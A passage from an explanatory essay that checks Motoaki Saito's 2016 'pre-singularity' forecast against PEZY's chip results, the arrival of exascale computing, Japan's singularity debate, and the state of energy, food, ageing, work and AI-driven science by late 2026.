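| PEZY-SC3 system efficiency | 40 gigaFLOPS per watt | 21.9 gigaFLOPS per watt |
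| Fourth generation | PEZY-SC4 in 2020, about 16,000 cores, 52.5 teraFLOPS | PEZY-SC4s, scheduled for 2026, 2,048 cores, 24.6 teraFLOPS |

The arrests and the loss of funding must have slowed the work, but the plan was already failing. In November 2017 the group's largest machine had about a fifth of the speed that Saito had called possible for that year. An exascale machine in 2018 would also have needed either the PEZY-SC3 or a 70-megawatt power supply for the older chip. The PEZY-SC2 was released in April 2017, more than two and a half years after the first PEZY-SC, so releasing the PEZY-SC3 by the end of 2018 would have been unusually quick. The group would then have had to build tens of thousands of the chips and make them run together, when it had needed a year to get 1,280 chips running stably in Shoubu.

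The PEZY-SC3 processor nearly reached its planned speed with about half the planned number of cores, but it fell further short of its planned power efficiency. An exaFLOPS would have required 25 megawatts at the efficiency Saito planned, but would take about 46 at the efficiency PEZY measured. The test system had 280 processors and ran at 1.95 petaFLOPS, about a tenth of Gyoukou's speed. It ranked 39th on the Green500 in June 2023. Hatta and colleagues point out that every system above it used one of four rival accelerators, all with special circuits for matrix arithmetic. The TOP500 benchmark favours such circuits, so PEZY's general-purpose cores may compare better on other work.

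In 2025 PEZY presented the PEZY-SC4s at Hot Chips, an annual conference on processor design. Its engineers estimated from simulations that the chip would reach 115 gigaFLOPS per watt, counting only the power used by the cores. Their comparable figure for the PEZY-SC3 was 51.6, more than twice what the complete system had achieved. If the planned PEZY-SC4s system falls short by the same proportion, it will reach about 49 gigaFLOPS per watt, below the 60 that Saito had planned for systems with the PEZY-SC4 in 2020. Its 360 processors would have a theoretical peak of 8.6 petaFLOPS, less than half of what Gyoukou achieved.

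PEZY has survived by finding narrower uses for its chips. Its engineers report that four PEZY-SC3 processors analyse a human genome in 33 minutes, compared with 37 minutes for eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. In June 2025 PEZY Computing announced support for PyTorch, a widely used software library for AI, and promoted its processors for generative AI in healthcare. The products it lists now also include software for medical imaging, the field in which Saito began. It plans to release a fifth-generation processor in 2027.

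### Exascale arrives elsewhere

Japan's government originally intended Fugaku to be the country's first exascale machine. While RIKEN was preparing to install it, The Next Platform estimated its peak at about 400 petaFLOPS. It would fall short of an exaFLOPS because RIKEN had 30 to 40 megawatts of power available, and reaching that speed with similar processors would have needed 60 to 80. In November 2020 Fugaku reached 442 petaFLOPS on the TOP500 benchmark, about 42 times the K computer's speed. It exceeded an exaFLOPS only on a separate test that allows less precise arithmetic.

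Fugaku used about 30 megawatts for that run, so it was only slightly more efficient than Gyoukou had been three years earlier. This is strong evidence that PEZY's approach to saving power was sound, at least for the benchmark. But Fugaku's designers had put much more effort into memory. Their processor used fast stacked memory throughout, which gave Fugaku 29 times the K computer's memory bandwidth, according to The Next Platform. Satoshi Matsuoka, who directed the RIKEN centre, said the goal had always been to run applications 100 times as fast as K. Only some programs could gain that much, but faster applications were closer to what Saito wanted from exascale than a high TOP500 ranking.

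Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, was the first machine to pass one exaFLOPS on the TOP500. It reached 1.1 exaFLOPS in the mid-2022 ranking and drew about 21 megawatts, less than a third of what 52 Gyoukous would have needed. Two Chinese machines had reportedly passed the mark in 2021, but their operators did not submit results to the ranking. Exascale computing therefore arrived one or two years after the date in Saito's book and three or four years after the date he gave in 2016.

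## How Japan received the forecast and how it had fared by late 2026

### The singularity debate in Japan

Saito's book came out just as the singularity was becoming a popular subject in Japan. Takuya Matsuda had been writing about it since 2012, partly presenting it as a way out of scarcity. In an article that year, he warned that the Earth could not support nine or ten billion people if countries such as China and India came to live like Japan, then introduced Kurzweil as someone with an extremely optimistic answer. In a 2014 paper, he wrote that the shortage was only decades away. Saito's promises of free energy and food addressed the same worry.

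In January 2015 the Information Processing Society of Japan, a professional body for computer scientists, devoted a special issue of its magazine to the singularity. In the editorial, *編集にあたって*, Masahiko Tsukamoto of Kobe University wrote that the idea was fairly popular in the West and attracted large research budgets there. Few people in Japan knew of it, and the government's long-term science strategy left it out. Tsukamoto finished the editorial in October 2014, before Saito's book appeared, so the issue was not a response to Saito.

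In *シンギュラリティをめぐる論点* (2015), Hideyuki Tokuda of Keio University doubted that laws and institutions would speed up along with technology. A robot walking on a Japanese public road counted as a vehicle, so its makers had to fit brake lights and indicators. Self-driving cars would need new rules on licences, insurance and software. Kurzweil, whom Tokuda had interviewed for Japanese television, had no such doubts. Tokuda's objection fits Saito's forecast well because the pre-singularity consists of changes to power stations, farmland and medicine, which governments regulate heavily. Machines could surpass human intelligence inside a laboratory, without those changes.

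Interest grew quickly after that. In November 2015 Dentsu-ho remarked that two years earlier few people would have reacted to the number 2045. Matsuda ran a lecture series called the Singularity Salon. The technology news site WirelessWire reported on talks there about brain enhancement, conversational AI and software modelled on the whole brain.

Tomohiro Inoue supplied the economic analysis in the debate. In *第二の大分岐* ("The Second Great Divergence", 2017), he asked what would happen if general AI, meaning AI that can handle almost any task a person can, replaced human labour completely. In the model set out in his 2026 slides, output Y equals AK, where K is the stock of machines and A is how much each machine produces. People save a share s of output and invest it in more machines, a share δ of the machines wears out each year, and A improves at a rate g. Output therefore grows at a yearly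 rate of g + sA − δ. Because A keeps rising, growth speeds up even if g is constant.

Suppose that people save 25% of output, machines wear out at 5% a year, technology improves by 2% a year and a machine produces a third of its value annually. The economy then grows by about 5% a year at first and by almost 14% after 35 years, when A has doubled. Today's economies cannot do this because extra machines need workers to run them. In a panel discussion, Inoue, Saito and colleagues (2017), in *What is the world's new common sense, "Singularity"? (Part 1)*, Inoue said that growth in such economies settles at around 2%. (The Saito on the panel was Kazunori Saito, a consultant, not the founder of PEZY.)

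In Inoue's model, employment and labour's share of income also fall towards zero, which is why he wants a basic income. The model assumes that machines can replace every worker and that land, energy and materials never run short. The free fusion power Saito forecasts would remove the limit on energy, so the two forecasts complement each other.

### Who took up the pre-singularity

Shumpei Kumon, a scholar of the information society at Tama University, discussed Saito's idea most fully. In *人類文明と人工知能Ⅰ* (2017), a study of AI and civilisation for the policy institute NIRA, Kumon called Saito the Japanese IT entrepreneur most worth watching. He gave the pre-singularity its own section, alongside theories by well-known American economists about machines replacing mental labour.

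Kumon drew partly on a talk that Saito had given to a study group. His account covers how people would live during the transition and what could go wrong, which the interview with Kentaro Watanabe does not. Saito suggested that governments could guarantee incomes or issue a new kind of currency, and that every home could have its own plant factory and its own energy source, such as a small fusion reactor. If households owned the equipment, no company could charge them a monopoly price. Saito also warned that if people handled the pre-singularity badly or reacted too late, humanity might vanish before the singularity.

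Kumon welcomed specialised AI and wanted a basic income alongside it. He described Inoue's plan to fund one by requiring banks to hold reserves equal to all their deposits. Only the government could then create money, and it would share the proceeds equally among citizens. But Kumon thought general AI would probably lead to human extinction, and he called for a worldwide ban on developing it. He was therefore willing to accept much of Saito's pre-singularity, but not the singularity that Saito hoped would follow.

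Matsuda disagreed with such bans. In *What is the world's new common sense, "Singularity"? (Part 2)*, he responded to an unnamed prominent researcher who had also called for one. He said that if Japan banned general AI, the United States and China would carry on. He also thought that AI could bring about the singularity without being conscious, and that people's fears were really about conscious machines. This is weak reassurance, because a machine can pursue a harmful goal without being conscious.

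Other critics thought the whole subject was overblown. Kumon quotes the philosopher Takehiko Daikoku, who called singularity theory big talk designed to attract attention. Hiroshi Maruyama, of the AI company Preferred Networks, said that general AI did not lie on the path of existing technology. These objections concern machine intelligence, not whether a supercomputer could make energy free. Kumon did not test that claim either. He repeated Saito's claims about fusion and free land and concentrated on the social consequences.

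It is hard to tell whether the fraud case changed how people used the term. The panel discussion appeared ten days after Saito's arrest and does not mention him, but the participants had probably met before the arrest. In June 2018 Inoue was still telling audiences to expect a turning point in 2030. His 2026 slides list forecasts by Kurzweil, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton, but not the one by Saito, his co-author. He may have left it out because of the case, or because he preferred names his audience knew.

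The term survived in popular writing. In an explainer that refers to a television series from 2020, IoTBiz's editors credit Saito with the term but don't mention the case. They add tiny robots in the bloodstream and daily life in virtual reality to the list of changes. These ideas are closer to Kurzweil's than to Saito's, so at least some later readers encountered a blend of the two.

### Energy and food

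By December 2026 no fusion power station was supplying the public with electricity. Saito had expected a small commercial reactor within five to ten years of 2016. ITER, the international experimental reactor under construction in France, is due to begin research operation in 2034, according to the schedule its managers announced in 2024. It will not generate electricity.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California provides a good test of Saito's belief that a fast enough computer could design a reactor. In June 2012 it had the world's fastest supercomputer, and its simulations had predicted that its giant laser would achieve ignition that year, producing more fusion energy than the laser delivered to the fuel. The experiments fell far short. Faster computers helped, but the laboratory did not succeed until December 2022, after ten more years of test shots had revealed problems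 that the simulations had missed. Even then, the laser system drew about 300 megajoules from the grid to produce about three megajoules of fusion energy.

The US Exascale Computing Project funded a program close to Saito's whole-reactor simulation. It joins models of the plasma's core and edge so that physicists can study how the two affect each other, but it has not led to a commercial reactor.

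Kumon reports that Saito blamed slow progress in both fusion and supercomputing on giant state-run projects and expected small private machines to do better. Investors in the many new fusion companies seem to share his view of fusion. He turned out to be wrong about supercomputing, since government laboratories, not PEZY, built the first exascale machines.

Computers have so far added to electricity demand, though Saito expected them to end the energy shortage. In *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency (2025) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or about 1.5% of the world's electricity. That is enough to run more than 2,200 machines like Frontier all year. The agency projected that data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, mainly because of AI, and warned that strained grids could delay about a fifth of planned data centre projects.

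The plan for free food had little chance without free energy. The American indoor-farming company Bowery closed in late 2024, and its rival Plenty filed for bankruptcy protection in March 2025. Both had mainly grown salad greens. In Japan, the supermarket price of rice roughly doubled in the year to May 2025, to more than ¥4,200 for five kilograms, and the government released rice from its emergency stocks. Housing also became more expensive, and the average new flat in Tokyo's 23 central wards has cost more than ¥100 million since 2023.

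### Ageing

By late 2026, no regulator had approved a treatment that slows human ageing. Japan's health ministry put life expectancy in 2024 at 87.1 years for women and 81.1 for men, up from 86.8 and 80.5 in 2014, when Saito was finishing his book. These gains were small, partly because of the pandemic, and fell far short of an end to ageing.

Even a real breakthrough would raise life expectancy slowly, because most people who took a new drug would not be close to death. An effective drug might therefore already exist without anyone knowing how well it worked. Such a drug would not by itself fulfil Saito's promise that people would be free of ageing within about ten years. Matsuda allowed much more time, guessing on the 2017 panel that people would stop dying of natural causes by 2045. He joked that 100 million Japanese would then stay indoors to avoid accidents.

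### Work and income

More people in Japan took jobs, although Saito had expected people to be free to give up work. The government's Statistics Bureau counted about 68 million people in work in 2025, roughly four million more than in 2015, even though the population had shrunk. Unemployment was about 2.5%. Many of the extra workers were women and older people.

The figures do not show how AI will affect employment later. The United States has early signs of the job losses that Inoue predicted. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2025) used payroll records to show that, since ChatGPT's release, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. But in Inoue's model total employment falls towards zero, and a fall among young workers in some occupations could have causes other than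 AI.

Losing jobs to AI would also not be enough to bring about Saito's society. People without wages still have to buy food and pay rent. They could live without work only if food and housing became free or somebody paid them an income, and no large country pays all its citizens enough to live on.

### The hypothesis and verification loop

Saito's loop has fared much better than his social promises, above all in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that each step follows from the ones before. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

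One program evaluated the ideas that another generated, and the evaluations improved the next ideas, much as Saito had described to Watanabe. People still had to translate the olympiad problems into Lean by hand.

Mathematics suits the loop because a proof only has to follow from the axioms, and a computer can check whether it does. A simulation cannot show whether nature obeys the laws in its program. Checking a proof also takes far less computing than simulating a reactor, so it doesn't require an exascale machine.

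In laboratory science, however, DeepMind's GNoME project (announced in November 2023) came close to Saito's loop. An AI model proposed new crystals, simulations based on known physics calculated whether each would be stable, and the results went back into the model's training. By the end, the simulations found that more than 80% of the structures the model picked out were stable. Saito had feared that only one AI hypothesis in 100 or 10,000 would survive testing.

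DeepMind's project predicted about 380,000 promising crystals, but making them is much slower than predicting them. When the results were published, other laboratories had independently made 736 of them, or about one in 500. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Saito was right in 2016 that testing would be the hard part. Simulation helped with the first round of testing, but researchers still have to make a material to find out what it is good for.

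### Simulation or trained models

Most of this progress came from training AI models. Saito expected exascale machines to make it possible to analyse proteins, but DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape in 2020, two years before Frontier passed an exaFLOPS. DeepMind said training took a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors. Instead of simulating how a protein folds, the model learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out over several decades, mostly by experiment.

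Saito was nevertheless right that AI would need enormous computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. A computer running at one exaFLOPS would need nearly eight months to do that. But training uses less precise numbers than most simulations do, and AI companies built their own data centres for it. Saito partly foresaw this, since he had planned a dedicated AI engine. He was wrong, though, to think that the engine would need an exascale simulator beside it before it could transform science.

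The new methods use simulation in training AI as well as in testing. AI weather models, for example, learn from decades of past weather that meteorologists reconstructed by combining measurements with conventional simulations. Saito, by contrast, wanted to use simulation to test the AI's ideas.

### The 2025 and 2030 dates

By Saito's own definition, the pre-singularity did not arrive in 2025. People still paid for energy, food and housing, still aged, and mostly still had to work. Kumon's account more generously treats the pre-singularity as a period that began in 2016, but almost any progress would then count in the forecast's favour, and the date could never be wrong. Saito had also made the 2025 date depend on public understanding keeping pace, but that condition does not explain why the forecast failed, because there was no cheap reactor for the public to accept or reject.

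Two claims about 2030 remain open: the book's date for the pre-singularity and the date Saito gave Watanabe for the singularity. Four years is very little time for the pre-singularity. Even if a company switched on a cheap fusion reactor in 2027, such reactors could not replace a country's power stations by 2030, and nobody could know by then whether people had stopped ageing. The singularity by 2030 looks far more plausible than it did in 2016, when AI was best known for winning board games, because general-purpose models now write software and solve difficult mathematical problems. The singularity will have come before the pre-singularity if machines surpass people by 2030 while households still pay for electricity.
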